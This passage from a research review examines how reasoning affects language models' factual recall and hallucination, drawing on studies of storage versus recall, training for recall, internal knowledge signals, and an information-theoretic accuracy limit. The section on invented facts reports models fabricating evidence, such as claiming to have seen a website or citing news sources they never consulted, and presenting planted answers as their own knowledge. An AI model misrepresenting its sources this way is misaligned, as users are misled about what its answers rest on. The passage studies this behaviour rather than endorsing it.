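| Its own reasoning, which listed all ten kings | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (right) |
| The list without the tenth king, reasoning off | Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev (right) |
| Text of similar length with no facts, reasoning off | Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king (wrong) |

The model could name the tenth king once the first nine were in its context. This is not an ideal test of whether related facts aid recall, because the list also helps the model count to the tenth. But related facts also helped overall on EntityQuestions, which includes questions that involve no such sequence, such as those about a singer's record label.

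Recalling where a medical code sits in its hierarchy can also help a model recall what the code means. In *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions about the meanings of medical codes. In one standard list, code 57.95 means replacing a urinary catheter. A reasoning model typically recalled the chapter first, then the range from 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure. When asked to answer directly, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, got 54% right, against 78% for DeepSeek-R1. When prompted to go through the hierarchy before answering, DeepSeek-V3 got 72% right and R1 got 79%. DeepSeek-V3 evidently held much of the information already but needed to go through the hierarchy to recall it.

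Some of the cues a model generates for itself are false. Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning traces containing a false fact led to the right answer less often. They estimated that keeping only traces whose facts all passed a web check would raise Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. This filtering has limited practical use, since a system that can check every fact on the web could look up the answer instead. It may be most useful in training, where developers could reward traces that contain correct facts.

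### Facts a model stores but cannot recall

Both explanations assume that the model had already stored the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this assumption in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, to distinguish facts that a model had never stored from those it had stored but could not retrieve.

To test whether the model has stored a fact, the researchers recreate the context in which the fact probably appeared during training. For example, one Wikipedia article says that three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The model receives the article's text up to the word "bassist" and has to continue it without reasoning. In a second version, it reads the passage and then answers a question about the missing name. If the model usually succeeds in either version,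 the researchers count the fact as stored.

The test for recall is stricter, and the model must pass it without seeing the passage. It usually has to answer four questions correctly. In two of them, which are worded differently, it must name the bassist who helped form the band. In the other two, it must name the band that Bobby Paterson formed with the three musicians. The researchers sampled eight responses to each question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be right.

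The table gives results for five of the models. All columns except the last are shares of all the facts tested. The last column is the share of stored facts that the model could not recall directly but could recall with reasoning.

| Model | Stored | Recalled directly | Recalled only with reasoning | Stored but not recalled | Recovered by reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98% | 72% | 15% | 11% | 58% |
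| GPT-5 | 95% | 62% | 22% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92% | 57% | 18% | 18% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 66% | 13% | 18% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 36% | 9% | 32% | 21% |

GPT-5 had stored nearly all of the facts but could recall fewer than two thirds of them directly. With reasoning, it recalled most of the rest. The models trained to reason used reasoning to recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5% to 20% of the facts that failed the storage test. This difference is good evidence that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. Some of the recalled facts that failed the test may be lucky guesses or inferences from other facts, and some may be stored facts that the test missed.

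The gap between storage and recall depends partly on how each is defined. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in one of two easy settings, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four harder questions. The figures also slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because they don't subtract facts that a model recalled directly and then got wrong when it reasoned. The facts come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so near-complete storage of them doesn't mean that models have stored the obscure specialist facts in AA-Omniscience.

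Reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited and most visited fifths of Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly as many of the rare facts (94.5%) as the popular ones (99.5%), but without reasoning it could recall only 63% of the rare facts it had stored, against 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

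Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, but 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than the others in multiple-choice form, so the models could recognise an answer that they failed to produce.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found an extreme form of this gap in three small open models. They trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal state whether a proposed answer was right. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts and the researchers had to supply it. Like the multiple-choice results, this shows that a model can hold enough information to recognise a fact without being able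 to state it.

When they reasoned, the models trained to do so were more often right at least once in eight answers, and they were also right more consistently. More varied answers would raise the chance of getting one right by luck, but would not explain the gain in consistency. The Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because the prompt asked them to, were mostly more likely to be right at least once but not more consistent. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning may therefore be a poor substitute for training, although Gemma 3 also differs from the other models in size and many other ways.

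Calderon and colleagues excluded abstentions when scoring each question. Their results show how many facts reasoning can recover, but not how many false answers a user would receive.

### Training models to recall better

Developers train models to reason mostly on mathematics and code. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) asked whether the style of reasoning this produces also suits recalling facts. They tested four reasoning models on two sets of general knowledge questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy, which fell by 6.9 points on average when they forced three open models to leave the chain of thought empty. On TriviaQA, gpt-oss-20b dropped from 60.1% to 45.2%.

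Telling the models to think step by step, which a reasoning model should not need, raised accuracy on these questions by a further 0.8 points on average. The same instruction slightly lowered the mathematics scores of three of the four models. The effect is small, but it suggests the models' default reasoning suits mathematics better than recall.

Ma and Hewitt then trained gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on TriviaQA questions, rewarding only the final answer and its format. The table shows how often the model's answers contained the right fact before and after this training.

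| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 25.5% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.1% |

The SimpleQA gain could be due to chance. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful traces helped less, reaching 63.8% on TriviaQA.

The training did not produce visibly better reasoning. The average trace on TriviaQA grew only from 94 to 107 tokens, and often the trained model just reached the right name sooner. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model went back and forth before settling on Abdul Hamid, an invented Pakistani writer, while the trained model's whole trace was "Answer: Rudyard Kipling." Ma and Hewitt gave no reward for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess could only help the model's score. They report how often the model was right, so it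 is unclear whether it also became more willing to guess.

Training can improve recall without any chain of thought. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small models to answer questions directly, without reasoning first. They removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Accuracy rose by an average of about 27% relative to the starting level, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 30% to 46% on Natural Questions. Prompting the models for a chain of thought before this training helped less, and didn't always help.

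After this training, models found as many right answers on Natural Questions in one or two attempts as they had in 16 or 32 attempts before. With 256 attempts, models without this training found almost as many as the trained ones. The training therefore mostly made rare right answers common and added few new ones. In the experiments that turned reasoning on and off, however, the advantage of reasoning often grew with more attempts. Reasoning may help models recall facts that this kind of training does not, or its advantage might also have disappeared beyond 100 attempts.

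To find out which part of the training improves recall, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on obscure facts that it had probably never seen, then tested it on unrelated, common facts that it had previously failed to recall. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers recovered 1% of these common facts, and reinforcement learning recovered 10%. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct attempts did almost as well as reinforcement learning, as long as the researchers kept collecting new attempts as the model improved. Practice at retrieving facts seems to have mattered more than the facts in the training questions.

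Training can also target factual priming directly. In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) first trained models to write down linking facts that helped a second, fixed model answer questions, and then trained them to answer on their own. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four tests it had not trained on rose from 39.3% to 41.4%. The models also received some retrieved facts with each question, so this was not purely a test of memory.

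None of these methods helped much on questions that a model almost never gets right. Yang and colleagues found no meaningful gain on SimpleQA, where their models started at about 4% to 5% accuracy. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a right answer only after the model has produced one, which seldom happened on SimpleQA.

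## How reasoning produces invented facts and false confidence

While reasoning, a model writes down related facts that can help it recall an answer, but nothing in the process ensures that those facts are true. A model can invent a detail, treat it as support for a guess and then give the guess as its answer. Published reasoning traces show this happening step by step. Larger studies have tried to measure how often false facts accompany wrong answers and to determine whether the network contains any sign that it lacks the fact it was asked for.

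### A guess that becomes a firm answer

Zhao and colleagues told gpt-oss-20b to answer only if it was sure, and asked it when John Mylopoulos, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, became a Fellow of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The reference answer is 1993.

At low effort, the model considered 2011, 2012 and 2014, leaned towards 2012, noted that it was uncertain and answered "I don't know". At high effort, it began by considering 2008 and 2004. It then wrote that the AAAI had named its first Fellows in 2001, which is false and rules out the right answer. It later suggested that Mylopoulos had received the award "maybe in 2005".

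Most of the remaining trace supports that year. The model wrote that it recalled reading an announcement of the award in 2005. It supposed that his CV might list the fellowship under 2005, then accepted this as correct. Later it wrote that the AAAI's website included him in its list of 2005 Fellows. The model could not see a CV or a website, and an accurate one would have given 1993. It repeatedly expressed doubt between these claims, but it moved from "not fully certain" to "fairly sure" and answered 2005.

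The model favoured 2012 in one trace and 2005 in the other, which suggests it had no firm memory of either date. The longer trace added text in favour of one guess but no evidence about the award.

In another example, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented support from named sources. It was asked for the amount of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006, and the reference answer is $3,000. With a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, the model planned a search, ran out of tokens and abstained. With 512 tokens, it reasoned as if it had carried out the search. The summary of its reasoning cited CNN, *The New York Times* and court documents as all giving the figure as $2 million, and the model answered with that amount.

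An early mistake can also mislead the rest of the trace. In one example, gpt-oss-20b had to name the main villain of a game that the developer of *Tiny Tina's Wonderlands* had released ten years before it. *Wonderlands* came out in 2022, but the model assumed 2024 and so picked the wrong earlier game. At low reasoning effort, it could not name a villain and abstained. At high effort, it made up a plot about an alien spaceship called the Ark and settled on the Ark as the villain.

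### Whether this is confirmation bias

Zhao and colleagues also measured where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared on average 45.7% of the way through at low reasoning effort and 17.2% at high effort. On FRAMES, the figures were 68.2% and 26.3%. The model also repeated the wrong answer more often in the longer traces, frequently with invented details.

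These percentages are shares of reasoning that was more than eight times longer at high effort, so a smaller percentage does not mean that the model reached the wrong answer after fewer tokens. If the traces that ended in wrong answers grew by the same factor, the wrong answer on SimpleQA first appeared about three times as many tokens into the trace, and the model then continued for about twelve times as long as at low effort. Most of the extra reasoning therefore came after the model had written down its eventual answer, and it did not lead the model to a better one.

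Zhao and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with confirmation bias, the human tendency to look for evidence that favours what one already believes. This is an interpretation, and simpler explanations could produce similar measurements. Once "2005" is in the trace, more text about 2005 becomes likely, whether or not the model has anything like a belief. Longer traces also have more room for repetition. The measurements cover only wrong answers, so they don't show whether right answers also appear early and recur.

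The network may also favour an answer before it writes anything. The trace would then justify the answer without having produced it. Hu and colleagues cite research in which models that reflected on their own answers mostly confirmed their first attempt. They also describe studies in which models wrote coherent justifications that did not match how they had reached their answers.

A stronger test is to give the model a wrong answer and see whether it invents support for it. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examines 2,763 responses in which models followed a wrong answer that researchers had planted. In some of them, the chain of thought presented the planted answer as the model's independent knowledge. When the planted answer placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick wrote that it had found a village of that name in Douglas County, Nebraska, though no such village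 exists. In another case, it wrote that a nonexistent video game called "Load" was real.

Here the wrong answer clearly came before the invented fact that supported it. Such inventions were uncommon. Llama 4 Maverick had by far the highest rate, at 15.2% of the responses in which it followed the planted answer, or about 9% after correction for counting errors.

### False facts and wrong answers

It takes many traces to show how closely false facts and wrong answers go together, and Gekhman and colleagues used 100 per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They took the lists of facts from their experiment on factual priming, which left out statements that gave away the answer. Otherwise, a wrong answer stated in the trace would itself have counted as a false fact. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each fact separately with web search. They excluded traces that contained no facts or facts the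 checker could not settle, and compared the rest.

| Test | Right answers when all facts were correct | Right answers when at least one fact was false |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of false facts, because hard questions tend to produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in 90% of traces and a hard one in 10%, whether or not the trace contains a false fact. If 10 of 100 traces for the easy question contain a false fact, and 90 of 100 for the hard one, then 82% of the traces without a false fact lead to the right answer, compared with 18% of the traces with one. The gap is 64 points even though the false facts had no effect on the answers.

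To deal with this problem, Gekhman and colleagues compared traces with and without a false fact for the same question. They used only questions with at least 10 traces of each kind, and left out those that the model always or never got right. For each question, they plotted accuracy with a false fact against accuracy without one, then fitted a line through the points. If false facts made no difference, the points would lie around a line with a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions. If the line passes close to the origin, a question that the model gets right in 50% of traces without a false fact would be answered correctly in about 42% or 43% of traces with one.

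This gap is much smaller than the one in the table, and chance may account for some of it. An accuracy based on as few as 10 traces is imprecise, and random error in the values along the horizontal axis flattens a fitted line even when there is no real difference. The average difference within questions would be a clearer measure. Even a real difference would not prove that the false fact caused the wrong answer, since mistaking one person for another early in a trace could cause both.

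The checker was instructed to mark a fact as false if it found no supporting evidence, so it probably marked some true but obscure facts as false. The researchers checked 20 of its labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but that is a small sample.

The simulation of choosing among traces, which weights every question equally, helps separate the value of having facts from the value of having correct facts.

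| Traces kept | Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified | Accuracy on EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Those that contain facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Those that contain only correct facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

On SimpleQA-Verified, about two thirds of the improvement came from keeping only traces that contained facts, true or false. Removing the traces with false facts added only 1.1 points. Clean traces led to correct answers 31.3% of the time in this test, against 41.4% in the earlier comparison, probably because more of the clean traces in that comparison came from easy questions.

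Models also often invent premises when they answer questions about video. *TRAPSBench* (2026) classifies about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models to questions that the video could not settle. Between 87% and 99% of these answers relied on something the video did not show. More reasoning did not make the problem worse in the Gemini models. The share was 87% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its normal setting and 96% with less reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 4 to 13 percentage points more often with reasoning on.

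### Loops and mismatched answers

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes two other ways reasoning can fail. In flaw repetition, a model keeps repeating the same faulty reasoning, perhaps in different words, and may run out of space before it answers. In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the one the model reached in its chain of thought.

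Yao and colleagues' example of flaw repetition comes from DeepMath-Zero, a small reasoning model. They asked it what a character in the television series *House of the Dragon* says about living in fear. The model produced a false quotation and repeated it with small changes. The researchers count this as a hallucination, but the model never gave an answer, so a user would not have received a false one.

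Their example of a mismatch comes from a model derived from DeepSeek-R1. When they asked it who founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, it settled on Freddie Keppard in its chain of thought, without much confidence, and then answered "Fred Hager". They list Keppard as the correct answer, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's, so both names are wrong. The final answer still differs from the one reached in the reasoning. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* includes a similar case, in which a Gemini model concluded that a document was wrong and then gave the document's answer.

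Yao and colleagues had another language model check wrong outputs from three reasoning models for these behaviours. The table gives the share of those outputs that showed each one.

| Model | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
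| Qwen model derived from DeepSeek-R1 | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Even for DeepMath-Zero, the two behaviours together account for at most 22% of the wrong outputs on SimpleQA. Most wrong answers therefore came from traces that neither looped nor contradicted the final answer. The three models differ in their kind of post-training, but also in size and starting model, so the table cannot show which difference matters.

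### A clinical distinction

In 1987, Michael Kopelman studied confabulation in patients with Alzheimer's disease and Korsakoff syndrome, a severe memory disorder. He distinguished spontaneous confabulation, which is confident, elaborate and coherent, from provoked confabulation, which consists of shorter wrong answers to direct questions. *The Character of Confabulation* applies this distinction to 200 answers that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small reasoning model, gave to TriviaQA questions.

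The classification measures how strongly the model favoured particular tokens as it wrote (a proxy for confident delivery), how much it elaborated, and the gap between its stated and actual confidence. The resulting categories agreed well with the labels that researchers gave 50 examples by hand.

Reasoning raised the share of questions the model got right from 3% to 17%, but it also made the model stop abstaining. With reasoning off, the model declined 69% of the questions. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them and confabulated on 66% (29% spontaneous and 37% provoked).

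The result may not apply to larger models. Developers trained this one to reason before every answer, so some of the refusals may have occurred because it was unused to answering without reasoning. The clinical comparison is also loose. Every answer was a response to a direct question, so "spontaneous" here describes the answer's style rather than what prompted it.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "confabulation" more narrowly to mean a wrong answer that a model gives no matter how people run it. The wrong date for Mylopoulos would not qualify, because gpt-oss-20b abstained at low effort.

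### Signals of knowing and not knowing inside the network

A model could avoid inventing many answers if it had an internal signal that a fact was missing and that signal led it to abstain. Researchers have found such signals, but the signals are incomplete and do not reliably control the answer.

One signal concerns whether a name is familiar. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) summarises two earlier studies of it, by Ferrando and colleagues on Gemma 2 and by Lindsey and colleagues on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both found internal features that activate on familiar names and suppress refusals. This could explain why a model answers when a person's name is familiar but it lacks the particular fact. Mylopoulos may be such a case, since gpt-oss-20b could describe his field but not date his award. However, Zhao and colleagues did not examine the model's internal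 state.

Kazei tested three small models on 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. With reasoning off, Qwen3-1.7B got 235 right, declined 147 and got 402 wrong. It declined only questions about recent events, and nearly all the questions in that group mention a year. It declined none of the 153 questions about obscure older facts and got about two thirds of them wrong. For example, when asked who won Best Actor at the 1968 Academy Awards ceremony, it confidently named the wrong actor. Recent dates seem to have triggered the refusals, rather than a lack of knowledge.

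Kazei then trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would refuse or give a wrong answer, using the network's internal state just before the first word of the answer. The wording of a question can also help predict this, so he compared the classifier with others that used only features of the question. Using the internal state improved accuracy by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the gain was only 2.2 points, which could be noise.

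Altering the models' internal states also changed their responses. In Qwen3-1.7B, shifting the state in one direction made most wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of them ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without altering its internal state, worked just as well. Shifting the state in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and left the right answers intact. Kazei concludes that this direction controls how the response opens rather than the information stored in the model.

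Other studies disagree about how far such signals can control a model. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, found internal directions associated with making up facts about unknown things, and changed the model's behaviour by adjusting them. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a network's internal state distinguished obscure real names from common ones almost perfectly, but that the direction that best detected hallucination was not the one that controlled it. A model's internal state can therefore clearly mark a name as unfamiliar without stopping the model from answering.

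A model's familiarity with a subject is also a poor guide to whether its answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) presents evidence that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is drawing on stored knowledge about the subject. A detector can often catch errors made without such knowledge, because the model's internal state looks different, but detectors have trouble when a wrong answer builds on a real association with the subject and the internal state looks much as it does for a correct answer.

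These studies mostly examine the moment before an answer. For reasoning models, it also matters whether the signal lasts through a long trace. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that the internal state after the first reasoning step helps predict whether the final answer will be wrong. The score was 0.787 for Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and using the full trace raised it only to 0.800. For a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the first-step score was 0.686. The Qwen result comes from only 89 examples, and the signal may partly reflect how hard each question is. The study describes the signal as diagnostic, not causal, so a model may carry it through the whole trace and still give the wrong answer.

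A long trace can make errors harder to detect. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) reports that reasoning sometimes obscures the internal signs that an answer is wrong, partly because a model can reach the same answer through many traces. Checking each step separately can also mislead, since a model may correct a false step later or drift away from the facts gradually. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore proposes scoring both the current step and the reasoning up to that point.

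## Why longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model lacks

The extra reasoning that gpt-oss-20b wrote about John Mylopoulos's award added no new evidence about the date. Zhao and colleagues show that it could not have, because just running a trained model for longer cannot produce more information about the true answer than the model's weights already hold. Their argument comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another. It limits how accurate a model can be on facts it never learned, but it still allows reasoning to bring out facts the model did learn.

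### Measuring what a model holds

An arbitrary fact is one that can't be inferred from other facts. A birthday is the standard example, because a person's name, job and home town give no clue to the date. Zhao and colleagues use a definition from Kalai and colleagues, in which each question has a list of equally likely answers and knowing the right answer to one question doesn't help with any other. A model can learn such a fact only from text that states it. Without that text, it has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday correctly.

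Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of eight equally likely options takes three such questions, since each answer halves the list. Identifying one of *m* equally likely options takes log₂ *m* bits, so a birthday among 365 equally likely dates takes 8.51 bits.

The mutual information between two things is the average number of bits of uncertainty about one that learning the other removes. Suppose a model's weights reveal only whether a person was born in the first or second half of the year. The mutual information between the weights and the birthday is then about 1 bit, and 7.51 bits of uncertainty remain. Because mutual information is an average, it describes a large group of similar facts, such as the birthdays of minor officials, rather than one person's birthday.

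### From the true answer to the model's answer

Information about the truth reaches the user through a chain. The true answer affects the training text and, through it, the trained model. The model produces a transcript, which is everything it generates in response to the question, and the final answer comes from the transcript:

true answer → trained model → transcript → final answer

The transcript can include much more than one chain of thought. A method may ask the model any number of questions, choose each one based on earlier responses, take a vote among many answers, or use the probabilities the model assigns to candidate answers. It is not allowed to change the weights or consult anything outside the model.

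Under these rules, the true answer can affect the transcript only through the weights. Each new question depends only on the text so far, and each response depends only on that question and the weights. If training produced identical weights in two worlds, but the same person was born on 3 March in one and on 9 October in the other, the model would produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities in both. Nobody could work out the birthday by reading them, however long they were.

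Zhao and colleagues state the result as a theorem. Let *A* be the true answer, *M* the trained model, *T* the transcript and *R* the final response, and let I(*A*; *M*) be the mutual information between the true answer and the model. For any given question,

I(*A*; *R*) ≤ I(*A*; *T*) ≤ I(*A*; *M*)

The final response cannot contain more information about the truth than the transcript, and the transcript cannot contain more than the model. This theorem follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result that processing data can preserve or lose information about where the data came from but cannot add any.

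### A limit on accuracy

Fano's inequality, a result from the 1950s, turns this limit on information into a limit on accuracy. If the weights hold an average of 1 bit about each birthday, at least 7.51 bits of uncertainty about the true date remain after the model answers.

Now consider how much information it would take to correct the model's answer. Stating whether the answer is right takes at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, giving the true date takes at most another 8.51 bits. With an error rate of *E*, the average total is at most 1 + 8.51*E* bits, and this has to cover the remaining 7.51. *E* must therefore be at least 6.51 / 8.51, or 76.5%, and accuracy can be at most 23.5%. In general,

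error rate ≥ 1 − (I(*A*; *M*) + 1) / log₂ *m*

This error rate counts abstentions as errors. The formula does not include the amount of reasoning, so the limit is the same whether a model writes 300 tokens or 30,000.

The limit is loose. A model with no information about birthdays would guess correctly once in 365 attempts, or 0.3% of the time, but the formula only rules out an accuracy above 11.7%. The same 1 bit can also lead to very different results, depending on what it consists of:

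| What the model holds | Accuracy if it always answers |
|---|---|
| The correct half of the year for everyone | 0.5% |
| The exact date for about 12% of people and nothing about the rest | 12% |
| One likely date for each person, right about 20% of the time | 20% |
| Limit from the formula | 23.5% |

### Answer rate and error rate

A limit on accuracy does not by itself determine how often a model hallucinates, because the model can abstain. The hallucination ratio is the product of two rates:

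hallucination ratio = answer rate × error rate among attempted questions

In the birthday example, the model can answer at most 23.5% of all questions correctly, so any answers beyond that share must be wrong. If it answers 60% of the questions, it gets at least 36.5% of all questions wrong. Answering 90% raises this minimum hallucination ratio to 66.5%.

The formula sets no minimum for a model that answers 23.5% of the questions or fewer. So hallucination is not inevitable, even for a model that knows very little. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

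The theorem implies that if a model lacks the facts and longer reasoning pushes its answer rate well above the limit on its accuracy, most of the additional answers will be wrong. It does not imply that longer reasoning makes a model answer more often. Zhao and colleagues observed this in some models and the opposite in Grok-3 mini, and both results are compatible with the theorem.

### When facts are not arbitrary

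Many questions are easier than the birthday example because their possible answers are not equally likely. If someone asks which country a member of the French parliament was born in, a model that has never encountered the politician can say "France" and will usually be right. Zhao and colleagues extend their formula to such cases by replacing log₂ *m* in the numerator with the actual uncertainty:

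error rate ≥ (uncertainty − I(*A*; *M*) − 1) / log₂ *m*

Suppose there are 100 possible countries, France is right 90% of the time, and the other 99 are equally likely. The uncertainty is 1.13 bits, and the lower bound on the error rate for a model with no information about the individual falls to 2%. Always guessing France would give an error rate of 10%.

Other facts can also narrow down an answer. A model that has seen a singer described as a Leo can reduce 365 possible birthdays to about 31, even if it has never seen the date. The theorem still holds, because the weights already contain the star sign, which is information about the birthday. Reasoning may connect the sign to the birthday. But Calderon and colleagues warn that answers a model infers without having stored the fact are less reliable, and that relying on them may encourage hallucination.

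Facts that follow entirely from rules are at the other extreme. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contrasts arbitrary facts with systematic ones, such as the results of calculations, and finds no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about systematic facts. Many benchmark questions combine the two. In the question about Pink Floyd and Picasso, for example, reasoning can connect the year to the album but cannot supply either fact if the model lacks it.

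The limit also applies only to closed-book questions. A document in the prompt can state the birthday, and a search tool can supply information that the weights lack, as Zhao and colleagues found when they tested one.

A model lacks more arbitrary facts when more of them are rare in its training text. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations seen exactly once indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often its statements are true. Post-training can lower this error rate.

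### Compute-limited and information-limited questions

The theorem is compatible with the evidence that reasoning helps models recall facts they cannot state directly, because a model can hold information without being able to use it at once. For example, the number 8,633 determines its prime factors, so in information theory anyone who sees the number already has all the information about them. Most people would still need to do some arithmetic to find that the factors are 89 and 97, even though the arithmetic adds no information.

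Standard information theory does not account for this difference. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) attributes the apparent paradox partly to the theory's assumption that whoever receives the data has unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of the information that an observer with limited computing power can use. Computation can increase this measure but not mutual information.

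Zhao and colleagues call a question compute-limited if the model holds enough information to answer it but has not fully extracted that information, and information-limited if the model holds too little. The same question can be compute-limited for a large model and information-limited for a small one. Reasoning doubled GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, so the model must already have held many of the facts needed to answer the questions. Reasoning did not improve the accuracy of the two Qwen3 models on the same test, and they may lack those facts.

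The filler experiment by Gekhman and colleagues is the clearest evidence that some questions are compute-limited. Repeating the sentence "Let me think." raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy. That sentence contains no information about any answer, so the additional right answers must have come from information already in the weights.

The distinction may also explain why some reasoning helps but more of it seldom does, since further reasoning can't recover anything more once the model has extracted the information it stores. This explanation is hard to test because nobody has measured how much information a large model stores about a particular answer. Researchers usually infer that a question was compute-limited from the fact that reasoning helped, so it is circular to then explain the improvement by saying the question was compute-limited. Calderon and colleagues avoid this circularity by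 testing storage separately, and they found that reasoning mainly recovers stored facts.

If accuracy stays flat as reasoning gets longer, the model may still hold the information in a form that reasoning fails to reach. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues also used their internal-state classifier to choose among the sampled answers, which improved accuracy by 12% relative to the model's default answer. They estimate that accuracy would have improved by a further 40% if the model had produced the right answers for the classifier to choose.

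Such hidden information is hard to demonstrate. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten simple features of the visible text predict whether a model's self-written answer is correct at least as well as classifiers that read the model's internal state. A classifier's success may therefore depend less on hidden knowledge than it seems to.

### Telling in advance which kind a question is

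Extra reasoning is worthwhile only on compute-limited questions, so it would be useful to identify them before the model starts reasoning. Most research has addressed the simpler problem of predicting whether the model's answer will be right.

In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the internal states of six open models after each had read a question but before it generated anything. Using TriviaQA questions, they averaged the states that preceded right answers and those that preceded wrong ones, and took the direction of the difference between the two averages. They then used this direction to predict which other questions a model would get right, and compared these predictions with the confidence the models stated when asked. Each score below is the probability that a question the model gets right ranks above one it gets wrong (0.5 is chance).

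| Questions | Internal signal | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.50–0.67 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The models' internal states clearly contain some information that predicts factual errors before they occur, but the models' stated confidence reflects it poorly. The signal still fails in individual cases; for example, one of Mistral 7B's highest-scoring wrong answers gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882. The signal was almost useless on mathematics problems, where success depends on the intermediate steps.

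The hardest errors to catch are still those based on a strong association, such as a claim that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city often mentioned with his name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* reports detector scores of only 0.48 to 0.69 for these errors in Llama 3, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors without such an association. Similarly, after the model was trained to refuse, it declined 82% of the questions where it had no association to draw on, but only 33% of those where a false association led it to a wrong answer.

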